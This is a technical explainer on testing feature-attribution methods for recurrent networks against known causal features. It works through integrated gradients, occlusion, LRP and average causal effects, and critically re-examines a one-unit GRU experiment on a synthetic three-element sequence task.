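# Testing attribution methods on recurrent networks with known causal features

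## What attribution scores claim, and why their errors are hard to locate

An attribution method gives each feature of an input a score for its contribution to one of a neural network's outputs. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a review or a sensor's readings over time. A saliency map, or heat map, shows the scores over the input, usually as colours. Attribution methods are commonly used for debugging. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) mentions medical image classifiers whose heat maps helped to expose that they relied on doctors' marks and tags in the pictures.

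An attribution map is useful only if the network depends on the features it highlights. For an ordinary trained network, nobody has an independent record of those features, so some researchers test attribution methods on small artificial problems. They generate sequences in which only certain elements carry information about the answer and obtain a recurrent network that solves the problem. They then replace elements to find out which ones change the network's output, and compare the result with the attribution scores.

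### Recurrent networks in brief

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time. At step $t$ it combines the new element $x^{(t)}$ with a vector of numbers from the previous step, the hidden state:

$$h^{(t)} = \tanh\left(W x^{(t)} + U h^{(t-1)} + b\right)$$

The weights $W$, $U$ and $b$ stay the same at every step, and a classifier usually computes its answer from the last hidden state. In a sequence of 100 elements, the third can therefore affect the answer only if its effect on the hidden state persists through 97 further updates.

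Simple recurrent networks have trouble learning over such distances. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second vector, the cell state $c^{(t)}$, and three gates that control it:

$$c^{(t)} = f^{(t)} \odot c^{(t-1)} + i^{(t)} \odot g^{(t)}, \qquad h^{(t)} = o^{(t)} \odot \tanh\left(c^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f$, input gate $i$ and output gate $o$ have entries between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current element and the previous hidden state with a sigmoid function. They set how much of the old cell state survives, how much of the new candidate $g$ enters, and how much of the result shows in the hidden state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) does without the separate cell. Its update gate $z$ blends the old state with a candidate $\tilde h$, and a reset gate $r$ decides how much of the old state goes into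 that candidate:

$$h^{(t)} = (1 - z^{(t)}) \odot h^{(t-1)} + z^{(t)} \odot \tilde h^{(t)}, \qquad \tilde h^{(t)} = \tanh\left(W x^{(t)} + U(r^{(t)} \odot h^{(t-1)}) + b\right)$$

Two properties of these networks make attribution difficult. Sigmoid and tanh flatten at their extremes, so a unit can carry decisive information while its gradient is close to zero. Gates also multiply one signal by another, so the combined effect of two inputs may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

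### Five methods

Let $F(x)$ be the output under study, $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the input features, and $R_i$ the score of feature $i$. In a sequence, each feature at each time step counts separately.

The gradient is the simplest score:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient saliency is meant to measure how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the feature. Its use for image classifiers goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which takes the absolute value of the gradient. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that this hides the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Other researchers keep the sign.

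Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the value of the feature:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, multiplying a feature's value by its gradient gives exactly the term that the feature adds to the output. In a nonlinear model, the product is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero, which is how *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) interprets it.

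Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The baseline is an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image or a vector of zeros in place of a word. The scores are meant to account for the whole change in output between baseline and input, and they sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

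Occlusion removes a feature and looks at what happens. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to images by covering one portion at a time. For single features with zero as the replacement value, the score is

$$R_i = F(x) - F(x_{[x_i = 0]})$$

It needs a separate run of the network for every feature, and the map can change a good deal depending on how many features are removed together.

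Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, aims to divide the value of the output among the inputs. It starts with the output's own value as "relevance" and hands it back layer by layer. A unit $i$ receives from each unit $j$ above it a share in proportion to what it fed into $j$:

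$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji} a_i}{z_j + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, r_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ the weight from $i$ to $j$, $z_j$ the total input to $j$ including its bias, and $\varepsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. The relevance that arrives at input $i$ is $R_i$.

This rule does not cover products of two signals, so applying it to an LSTM requires an extra convention. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) follows earlier work in treating the gate as a fixed multiplier, assigning all the relevance to the signal that passes through and none to the gate. An input that only opens or closes a gate therefore receives no relevance through that gate, however much the output depends on it.

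When each time step holds a vector, such as a word embedding, researchers must also choose how to combine the scores within a step. Hao sums them, while Bastings and colleagues also compare norms and means for the gradient. Scores of $+1$ and $-1$ within one step sum to 0, but their absolute values sum to 2, so the same gradients can make a word look irrelevant or important.

### One function by hand

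Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a two-input network that saturates. Its output is

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

which equals $x_1 + x_2$ up to a ceiling of 1. Take one input below the ceiling, $(0.3, 0.4)$, and one above it, $(1, 1)$, with zeros as the baseline.

| Method | Scores at (0.3, 0.4) | Scores at (1, 1) |
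|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3, 0.4 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 0.3, 0.4 | 0, 0 |

Below the ceiling the function is linear and the last three methods agree. At $(1, 1)$ the function is flat, so the gradient is zero and so is its product with the input. Occlusion also gives zero because $F(0, 1)$ and $F(1, 0)$ are both still 1. Integrated gradients follows the line $(\alpha, \alpha)$ from the origin. The output rises until $\alpha = 0.5$ and then stays level, so the average gradient is 0.5 for each input, and the two scores sum to $F(1,1) - F(0,0) = 1$. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP coincides with gradient times input when all the nonlinearities are of this clipped-linear kind, so LRP also gives zero here.

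All of these numbers are calculated correctly. The inputs are redundant, so removing $x_1$ alone changes nothing, while removing both inputs takes the output from 1 to 0. Occlusion and integrated gradients measure different things about the inputs, and it would be wrong to conclude from occlusion's two zeros that neither input matters.

Products cause a different dispute. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, take $F(a, b) = ab$ with the baseline $(2, 2)$. For the input $(3, 5)$, integrated gradients assigns 3.5 to $a$ and 7.5 to $b$. For $(3, 100)$, it assigns 51 and 245. They call this misleading because $a$ is 3 both times, yet its score grows about fifteenfold. But raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the product when $b$ is 5 and 100 when $b$ is 100, so the larger score reflects a larger effect of $a$ at the second input. Their alternative, the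 average causal effect, averages over the other inputs and so describes the feature in general. It is hard to call either score an error until someone specifies whether they want the feature's effect at a particular input or its average effect. A similar ambiguity arises for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a rival method from economics splits it equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either is somewhat subjective.

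### When a map looks wrong

When a map gives a high score to a feature that ought to be irrelevant, the method may have erred, or the score may be correct because the network learned in training to depend on that feature. The map looks the same in both cases. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe this ambiguity as a central obstacle to designing attribution methods, and it is why Hao replaces trained networks with ones whose weights are set by hand.

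Sundararajan and colleagues identify another possible source of error, the altered inputs used in testing. Many tests delete the highest-scoring features and measure how far the output falls, but the altered input may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. They report that no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. Comparing attribution maps with human expectations doesn't solve the problem either. In one of their examples, integrated gradients highlights part of the leaf around a cabbage butterfly. A test that measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the butterfly would count those pixels as errors, though the leaf may well have helped the network recognise the insect.

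Comparing the scores with those from a second method doesn't show which are right either, because methods can disagree. Bastings and colleagues show four attribution maps of one film review for the same language model. Two of the methods give the word "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input gives it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who suspects that the model associates certain names with good reviews learns very little from these maps.

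Sundararajan and colleagues responded with axioms. One of them, sensitivity, requires that if an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the output also differs, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this axiom where the function is flat. They also argued that integrated gradients is uniquely suited among a class of similar methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove four new characterizations in their place. Axioms narrow the choice of method by constraining how scores behave across functions, but checking a suspicious map from a particular network still requires knowing what that network depends on.

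### Three things that people call ground truth

The designer of an artificial task knows where the information is, but that doesn't settle which attributions are correct. "Ground truth" can mean the features that carry class information, the features that a perfect solver needs, or the features that this particular trained network uses, and these can differ even when there are only two features.

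Let the label be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. Feature $x_1$ always equals the label, and $x_2$ equals it nine times in ten. Consider three networks that predict the class from the sign of their output:

- Network A computes $x_1$.
- Network B computes $x_2$.
- Network C computes $2x_1 + x_2$.

A ground-truth mask is made along with the data and records which features are informative. Both features are informative here, so the mask marks both, although a perfect solver needs only $x_1$. The features used are $x_1$ in A, $x_2$ in B, and both in C.

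These networks are linear, so the gradient gives their dependence on the inputs exactly: $(1, 0)$ for A, $(0, 1)$ for B and $(2, 1)$ for C. B's map describes B exactly, but it misses a feature when compared with the mask and is completely wrong when compared with the perfect solver. Accuracy distinguishes B from the others, because B is right only 90 percent of the time, but it does not distinguish A from C, which both classify every case correctly. If $x_2$ also matched the label every time, all three networks would be equally accurate, and a perfect solver could use either feature, so there would be no single feature it needs.

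A feature counts as used if changing it alone changes the output for at least one setting of the other features. Network B does not use $x_1$, because changing $x_1$ has no effect on the output at any value of $x_2$. The saturating function uses both of its inputs. At $(1, 1)$, replacing $x_1$ with zero has no effect, but when $x_2$ is held at zero, the same replacement changes the output from 1 to 0. The same is true with the roles of $x_1$ and $x_2$ swapped.

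### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard for faithfulness is what the network itself depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. The worst case they describe is a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of why a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

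They also show how a useful explanation can be mistaken for a faithful one. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlights are random, because the sensible-looking ones appear with the correct answers.

Two of their guidelines follow from the distinction. Evaluations of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of explanation quality nor human labels of what the model ought to rely on. A model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do, and a faithful map of network B highlights $x_2$ even in the one case in ten where relying on $x_2$ produces the wrong output. The second guideline poses a problem for artificial benchmarks, because a ground-truth mask is a designer's record of what a model could sensibly rely on. The mask can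 be used to judge faithfulness only once someone has shown that the network depends on the features it marks.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be strictly faithful, and they call for assessing degrees of faithfulness on particular models, tasks and kinds of input. They also observe that heat maps assume the parts of an input contribute independently. They do not endorse this assumption, and the saturating function above violates it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about evaluating faithfulness, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

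### Intervening on an input

To find out what a network uses, it is not enough to watch which features go along with its output. Network B shows why. It ignores $x_1$ altogether, but among the cases where $x_1 = 1$ its average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[F_B \mid x_1 = 1] = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

and among the cases where $x_1 = -1$ it is $-0.8$. Anyone who only observed the network would conclude that $x_1$ drives it. The label is a confounder, a common cause of both features, and $x_1$ merely keeps company with the feature that B reads.

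An intervention breaks that company. The notation $do(x_1 = 1)$, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means setting $x_1$ to 1 from outside and leaving everything else as it would have been. Feature $x_2$ keeps its usual distribution, half $+1$ and half $-1$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[F_B \mid do(x_1 = 1)] = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$$

The result for $do(x_1 = -1)$ is also 0, and $x_1$ has no effect on B. Interventions like this are difficult or impossible in much of science, but on a neural network they only require overwriting one number and running the network again.

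Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that gradients and perturbations are already narrow interventions. Each compares the output for one input before and after one feature is changed. Occlusion sets the feature to zero, and the gradient takes the limit as the change shrinks to zero.

The drawback of intervening is that it creates combinations of features that are rare in the data. In the example, when $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$ one time in ten, but under the intervention this rises to half the time. If the two features always agreed in the data, that pair would never appear in training. The network's response to it would then show how the network behaves on an off-distribution input, which may differ from how it behaves on ordinary ones.

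### The steps of the test

1. Write a program that generates labelled sequences, and have it save a ground-truth mask with each one.
2. Train a recurrent network on the sequences, or set its weights by hand, and measure its accuracy on fresh sequences.
3. Compute the attribution maps. Fix the baseline, the output to explain and the way of combining scores within a time step beforehand, because Bastings and colleagues found that such details can change a method's performance significantly.
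4. Replace one element at a time with a value from a chosen distribution, run the network again and record whether its output changes. This replacement is called imputation. If elements may be redundant, test each one again with others already replaced.
5. Compare the maps with the elements that the network turned out to use, and separately with the mask. If a map departs only from the mask, the likely explanation is that the network learned something other than what the designer intended. If it departs from the replacement results, that counts against the method, provided the replacement values were ordinary enough for those results to be trustworthy.

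## A complete test: the sequence task with three informative elements

In 2019, Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a task small enough to follow number by number. They trained a recurrent network with a single hidden unit to sort short sequences into two classes. They made attribution maps with their own causal method and with integrated gradients, then replaced three elements in turn to see which map was right. They concluded that their own method's map was right. Their results support this for the one network they trained, though the margins are small and an error rate of about 1% is hard to explain.

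### How the program makes a sequence

Each sequence is a list of single numbers, of which the first three carry information about the class. To make one, the program does the following:

1. It picks a length between $T$ and $T + 5$, with $T = 10$.
2. It chooses class 1 or class 0 with equal probability.
3. It draws the first three elements from a normal distribution with mean $+1$ for class 1 and mean $-1$ for class 0.
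4. It draws the remaining elements from a normal distribution with mean 0, whatever the class.

The spread is 0.2 in every case. Here is a made-up sequence of class 1 with eleven elements, taking 0.2 as the standard deviation:

$$1.13,\; 0.82,\; 1.05,\; -0.21,\; 0.07,\; 0.31,\; -0.14,\; -0.02,\; 0.18,\; -0.27,\; 0.11$$

The ground-truth mask marks only the first three positions. The written recipe gives a distribution only for elements up to $x^{(10)}$, counting from $x^{(0)}$. The longest sequences have a few more elements, which presumably follow the same noise distribution.

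The program chooses the class before it draws the informative elements, and this affects what "causal" can mean here. Suppose someone changes the first element of the example from 1.13 to $-1$. The sequence still belongs to class 1, because the program had already settled that. The network's output may change, because the network computes it from the elements. The arrows run like this:

$$\text{class} \;\longrightarrow\; x^{(0)}, x^{(1)}, x^{(2)} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{network's output}$$

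So the three elements cause the network's prediction but not the label. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call them causal for class prediction, which is true only in this sense.

Because of this order, the label doesn't depend on the elements. It stays valid after someone replaces one of them, so the network's answers can still be marked against it. If the program had computed the label from the elements, for example by checking whether their sum was positive, replacing one could change the correct answer as well as the network's.

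The class is also a confounder for the three informative elements, so watching the network classify ordinary sequences would not show which of them it uses. The causal method allows inputs to share a hidden common cause but assumes that they do not cause one another, and the generator satisfies that assumption exactly.

### A task designed to test memory

The task is a shortened version of one that Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) devised in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* to test whether recurrent networks could learn to retain information. They wanted a minimal problem that a network could solve only if it stored information for an arbitrary time, resisted irrelevant input and was trainable. In their problem, the first few values of a sequence determine its class, and the rest are noise with mean zero. The network predicts the class at the end of the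 sequence.

They showed that a single recurrent neuron can hold the necessary bit:

$$a^{(t)} = w \tanh\left(a^{(t-1)}\right) + x^{(t)}$$

The neuron's activation is $\tanh(a^{(t)})$. If the weight $w$ is greater than 1, the neuron has two stable states, one positive and one negative. A large enough input moves it from one state to the other if it lasts long enough. Inputs below a critical size never change its sign, however long they last.

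With $w = 2$, the critical size is about 0.53. When the neuron starts at zero and receives the example sequence, its activation is 0.81 after the first element and 0.98 after the second. During the noise it stays between 0.93 and 0.98, and it finishes at 0.96. With the signs of the first three elements reversed and the same noise, it finishes at $-0.95$, so the sign of the activation still indicates the class after eight irrelevant inputs.

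By contrast, the derivative of the final activation with respect to the third element is only about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ in the original run. Each noise step multiplies the derivative by $w(1 - \tanh^2 a)$, which is small when the neuron is firmly in one of its stable states. Bengio and colleagues proved that whenever a network stores a bit this way, robustly against noise, its derivatives with respect to early states shrink exponentially with time. They were concerned with training, which depends on those derivatives, but the result also matters for attribution because plain gradient saliency would give almost nothing to the elements that decided the answer.

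Their experiments tested memory separately from classification. They let training choose the first three input values directly instead of supplying informative inputs. This should have been easier than learning to compute those values, but with sequences of 20 elements, training seldom succeeded when the noise was large or the starting weight was small. With the noise variance fixed at 0.2, success was extremely hard to reach on longer sequences.

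Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, called this problem the "2-sequence problem" and used it to test their new network. In the version with three informative elements, those elements are exactly $+1$ for class 1 and $-1$ for class 2, and the rest are noise with mean 0 and variance 0.2. They then added the same noise to the informative elements, and this variant is the closest predecessor of the 2019 task.

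| | LSTM paper, exact signal | LSTM paper, noisy signal | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative elements | $+1$ or $-1$ | $+1$ or $-1$ plus noise | $+1$ or $-1$ plus noise |
| Stated noise | variance 0.2 | variance 0.2 | 0.2, kind not stated |
| Sequence length | 100 to 110 | 100 to 110 | 10 to 15 |
| Network | LSTM, 3 memory cells | LSTM, 3 memory cells | GRU, 1 hidden unit |
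| Reported error | 0.02% | 0.83% | 1.06% |

The error rates are not quite comparable, because Hochreiter and Schmidhuber counted any output more than 0.2 from its target as a mistake. They also ran versions with one informative element and with sequences of at least 1,000 elements.

They considered the problem a weak benchmark because repeatedly guessing random weights solved the exact-signal version faster than their LSTM or any other method with published results. They kept it to show that an LSTM could handle signal and noise on the same input line.

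An easy task is useful for testing attribution because a tiny network can learn it and the informative positions are known. But a network gains little on this task by using all three informative elements. The LSTM results on the noisy version already suggest this. With a variance of 0.2, a rule that averages all three elements would get about 5 sequences in 100,000 wrong, while a rule that reads only one would get 1.27% wrong. The trained LSTMs, at 0.83%, were much closer to the one-element rule. Some of the gap between the LSTMs and the averaging rule must come from the stricter definition of a mistake and from stopping the training early, so it doesn't prove that the LSTMs neglected an element. The comparison does show that a network can score well on this task while making poor use of the available evidence.

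### One hidden unit and two maps

The 2019 network was a GRU with one input, one hidden unit and one output, all with sigmoid activations. It had to store all its information about a sequence in a single number and retain it through seven to twelve noise elements. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.94%.

They made a map with each method. An element's causal score is its average causal effect at the value it takes in the sequence. This effect is the network's output averaged over the other inputs, with the element held at that value, minus a baseline. They chose integrated gradients for comparison because it satisfied all but one of the axioms they considered.

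| Element | Causal score | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| $x^{(0)}$ | about 0.48 | about 0.51 |
| $x^{(1)}$ | about 0.72 | about 0.28 |
| $x^{(2)}$ | 0 | about 0.2 |
| later elements | 0 | 0 |

In a simple check against the mask, both methods visibly highlight only informative elements. Integrated gradients does better on this check because it marks all three, while the causal map marks only two.

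Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept only the positive contributions in their maps, so a zero can mean that the original score was either negative or zero. This applies to the third element in the causal map and to every noise element in both maps.

The sizes of the scores are not directly comparable either. The integrated gradients scores must sum to the change in output from the baseline, while the causal scores have no fixed total and here add up to 1.20. The positive integrated gradients scores add up to 0.99, and the output can only range from 0 to 1, so unless the figure hides sizeable negative scores, the network must assign the baseline firmly to class 0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't state which baseline they used. If it was a sequence of zeros, the usual choice, then an absence of signal leads the network to predict class 0, and the scores measure how much each input moved the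 output away from that default.

### Replacing the three elements

The causal map assigns no attribution to the third element, although the task was designed to make that element informative. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argued that the map was right because the network had not learned to use the element.

To check, they made three copies of the test data. In each copy, they replaced one of the three informative elements with a random draw from the noise distribution (mean 0, spread 0.2) and left everything else unchanged. They ran the trained network on each copy and recorded the average test error.

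| Replaced element | Average test error |
|---|---|
| $x^{(0)}$ | 0.01068 |
| $x^{(1)}$ | 0.01072 |
| $x^{(2)}$ | 0.01059 |
| none | 0.01059 |

When the third element was replaced, the error stayed the same to five decimal places. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that the GRU "does not even look at the third feature" before it labels a sequence. They argued that integrated gradients failed to show this because the values of the other inputs biased its scores.

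The result is good evidence that the mask is the wrong standard for this network. Scoring the two maps against the mask would have favored integrated gradients because it credited an element whose replacement did not change the average error. However, an unchanged error may not show that the network ignores an element altogether. Bengio and colleagues' neuron still ends at 0.96 if a noise value of $-0.15$ replaces the third element of the example, even though that element enters the neuron's sum in the same way as the other two.

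The rows for the first two elements also support the causal map. Replacing the second element raised the error more than replacing the first (0.00013 against 0.00009). The causal scores also rank the second element above the first (0.72 against 0.48), while integrated gradients ranks the first above the second (0.51 against 0.28). Chattopadhyay and colleagues discuss only the third element.

The agreement on order is weak evidence, because the two errors differ by only 0.00004 and Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't state how many sequences they tested. Also, the errors are averages over a test set, while a causal score depends on the element's value in a particular sequence. A first element of 1.4 could get a higher score than a second element of 0.8, even in a network that generally relies more on the second. Chattopadhyay and colleagues present the scores as explanations of individual decisions,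 but they don't give the sequence used for their figure. Even the contrast with the third element is small, since replacing either of the others raised the error by only about 1%.

The replacement results therefore match the causal map slightly better than the map from integrated gradients does. The experiment has only one trained network and three elements to rank, so it can't show which method is more reliable in general.

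### Is 0.2 a variance or a standard deviation?

The recipe gives the noise as $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.2)$, where 0.2 could be the variance or the standard deviation. Most mathematical writing puts the variance there, which would make the standard deviation $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$, but common programming libraries expect the standard deviation. Variance would be the natural guess, because the LSTM paper specifies it and Chattopadhyay and colleagues say they followed a similar procedure.

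The replacement errors suggest the opposite. Suppose that 0.2 is the variance and that the network ignores the third element. If noise replaces either the first or the second element, the network can use only the other one, and even the best possible rule would misclassify 1.27% of sequences. This minimum is the same if the error is the average distance between the network's output and the label instead of the share of wrong answers.

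A standard deviation of 0.2 fits much better. For a rule that answers class 1 whenever $x^{(0)} + x^{(1)}$ is positive, replacing either element with noise would raise the error by about 0.0002. This is only a rough check because the GRU is not this rule, but the reported rises of 0.00009 and 0.00013 are of the same order.

The public code of Chattopadhyay and colleagues includes a notebook for the synthetic dataset, and the line that draws the noise would show which reading is correct. Anyone rebuilding the task should check it, because the two readings give quite different problems. With a standard deviation of 0.2, each informative element identifies the class almost perfectly by itself. A replacement value near 0 is then also about five standard deviations from the values the network normally saw in that position, so the replacement test depends on how the network behaves on off-distribution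 inputs.

### The unexplained one percent

Settling on a standard deviation makes the network's accuracy harder to explain. The sign of a single informative element would indicate the wrong class about 3 times in ten million, so a network that correctly detected and retained just one of these signs should make almost no mistakes. An accuracy of 98.94% means about 10,600 mistakes in a million, which overlap between the classes can't explain.

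The later elements might affect the prediction. The network has to keep its answer in one number while up to twelve noise values act on it, and these could occasionally push that number across the decision threshold. If so, the GRU depends on features that carry no information, which would be the most interesting thing about it. An attribution map of a correctly classified sequence might not show this dependence at all. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced only the first three elements, so their experiment didn't test the later ones. One more run, drawing fresh noise for every later element and counting the changed predictions, would have tested the idea.

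There may also be no mistakes. The average test error on unaltered data is 0.01059, which matches the 1.06% error implied by the stated accuracy, so it looks like the share of sequences the network gets wrong. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't define the term.

"Average test error" could instead mean the average distance between the network's output and the label. An output of 0.99 for a sequence of class 1 would then count as an error of 0.01, even though the prediction is correct. If the accuracy figure came from the same quantity, the network could be classifying nearly every sequence correctly, and there would be no missing mistakes to explain. This reading would also strengthen the case that the network ignores the third element. An average distance would reflect even small changes in the output that never change a prediction, and the reported error stayed the same to five decimal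 places.

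## Computing the average causal effect of an input in a recurrent network

In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' map for their one-unit GRU, the three informative elements had causal scores of about 0.48, 0.72 and 0. Each score is the element's average causal effect (ACE) at its value in the sequence. They estimate the ACE with an approximation that can get even the sign wrong on data like theirs. Even an exact ACE can be zero for an input that determines the answer.

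### Reducing the network to one function

A structural causal model has a set of variables, a function that computes each variable from its direct causes, and outside variables that supply all the randomness. A feedforward network already fits this description because each unit is a function of the layer below and outside variables determine the inputs. Two inputs may share an outside cause, just as the class is a shared cause of the informative elements.

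A recurrent network has a loop, because the hidden state feeds into itself, and a causal model with loops may not define a single probability distribution. Unrolling the network removes the loop by giving each time step its own copy of the hidden state. Chattopadhyay and colleagues then eliminate the hidden units by substitution. If $\varphi$ updates the state, $\psi$ reads the answer from it and $h$ is the starting state, a network that reads three elements becomes

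$$y = \psi\Big(\varphi\big(x^{(2)}, \varphi(x^{(1)}, \varphi(x^{(0)}, h))\big)\Big) = F(x^{(0)}, x^{(1)}, x^{(2)})$$

They call this marginalising out the hidden units, but the units are deterministic, so the step involves no averaging or approximation. $F$ is the function the network already computes.

If no input causes another, intervening on $x_i$ does not change the joint distribution of the other inputs. So in the three-element task, $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ are still near $-1$ in half of all sequences when $x^{(0)}$ is set to 1.

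### The average and its baseline

The score of feature $i$ at the value $\alpha$ is

$$\mathrm{ACE}_i(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha')]\, d\alpha'$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the feature's range. The direct way to compute the first term is to take a set of ordinary sequences, overwrite the feature with $\alpha$ in every one, run the network and average the outputs. Statisticians know this average as partial dependence, and they have long plotted it to show how a model responds to a feature. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, suggest exploring how such plots relate to their own causal scores. With inputs that do not cause one another, the ACE is a partial dependence curve shifted to average zero over the feature's range.

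Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose this averaged baseline because a fixed one, such as zero, makes scores depend on where zero lies on the input's scale. If the output doesn't respond to the feature on average, both terms are equal and the score is zero.

But a zero can also mean that the value lies in the middle of its range. For a network that computes $F(x) = x$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1, the ACE of $x = 0$ is zero, although $x$ is the only input. The uniform average also heavily weights values near 0, which the informative elements of the three-element task almost never take. Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow a different distribution of interventions, or a chosen reference value, when there is a reason to use one.

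### The second-order shortcut

Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid averaging directly because they expect the estimate to have a high variance when there are many inputs, and because running the whole training set for every value of $\alpha$ takes time. The first reason is weak for a classifier. An output between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so an average over 10,000 independent sequences has a standard error of at most 0.005, however many inputs the network has. The running time matters for a large network, but hardly for a GRU with one hidden unit.

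Their shortcut replaces the network with a quadratic approximation around a single point. Let $\mu$ be the vector of mean inputs, with $\alpha$ in place of the mean of $x_i$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, with zeros in the row and column of $x_i$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] \approx F(\mu) + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,l} \frac{\partial^2 F(\mu)}{\partial x_j \, \partial x_l} \, \Sigma_{jl}$$

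The first term is the output for one artificial input, in which every other feature has its average value. The second corrects for the curvature of the network at that point. First-order terms vanish because deviations from the mean average to zero. The formula is exact if $F$ is at most quadratic in the other inputs. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on how well the curvature at $\mu$ describes the network where the data lie.

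Computing all the second derivatives is slow with many inputs, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues get the sum from a few extra runs of the network slightly to either side of $\mu$. For a network that classified handwritten digits, this cut the time per computation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04. In a plot, the fast and exact versions of the second-order term agree almost perfectly. But both come from the same quadratic approximation, so their agreement doesn't show how close either is to the true average.

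In the last step, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeat the calculation for evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and fit a polynomial, which they call a causal regressor, to the estimates. They choose its degree with a Bayesian procedure that discourages overfitting. Integrating the polynomial over the feature's range gives the baseline, and scoring a new input then only requires evaluating the polynomials.

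The curves also give an overview of a network. On a standard dataset of iris flowers, they show that small petals favour one species, medium petals a second and large petals a third. A limitation of this overview is that two sequences with the same first element always get the same score for that element, even if the network puts them in different classes.

### When outputs become inputs

A network that only classifies a sequence needs no further changes, because once unrolled it is an ordinary function of its inputs. But some recurrent networks predict the next element and use that prediction as the next input. In these networks, an intervention at time $s$ also changes later inputs, so the usual means and covariances of those inputs no longer apply.

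For this case, Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a second algorithm, which estimates the effect on the output at a later time $t$:

1. Take every training sequence up to time $s$ and set the chosen feature at time $s$ to $\alpha$. Earlier elements stay as they are.
2. Run the network, append its output as the next input, and repeat until time $t$.
3. Compute the means and covariances of the inputs in these simulated sequences.
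4. Put them into the second-order formula, then start again with the next $\alpha$.

The quadratic approximation seems to save almost no computation here. After step 2, the network has already run on every sequence, and getting its output at time $t$ takes at most one more step per run. Averaging those outputs would estimate the effect without the approximation.

Going back through a long sequence is expensive, so they also limit how far back to look. The limit is

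$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max\left\{k : \left|\det \frac{\partial y^{(t)}}{\partial x^{(t-k)}}\right| > 0\right\}\right]$$

For each sequence, the method finds the earliest time step at which the matrix of derivatives has a non-zero determinant, then averages the resulting lags to get $\tau$. The argument is that a zero determinant rules out a one-to-one relation between that step's inputs and the output. The amount of computation then grows with $\tau$ instead of with the sequence length.

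The determinant is a poor test of whether an early input matters. If a network reads $(a, b)$ and outputs $(a, a)$, the determinant is zero although the output depends entirely on $a$. The determinant also exists only if there are as many outputs as inputs per step. In a smooth network, derivatives are rarely exactly zero, so the limit depends on rounding or a chosen threshold. A threshold would be risky for networks that store information in saturated units, such as Bengio and colleagues' neuron, because even a decisive element has a derivative close to zero there.

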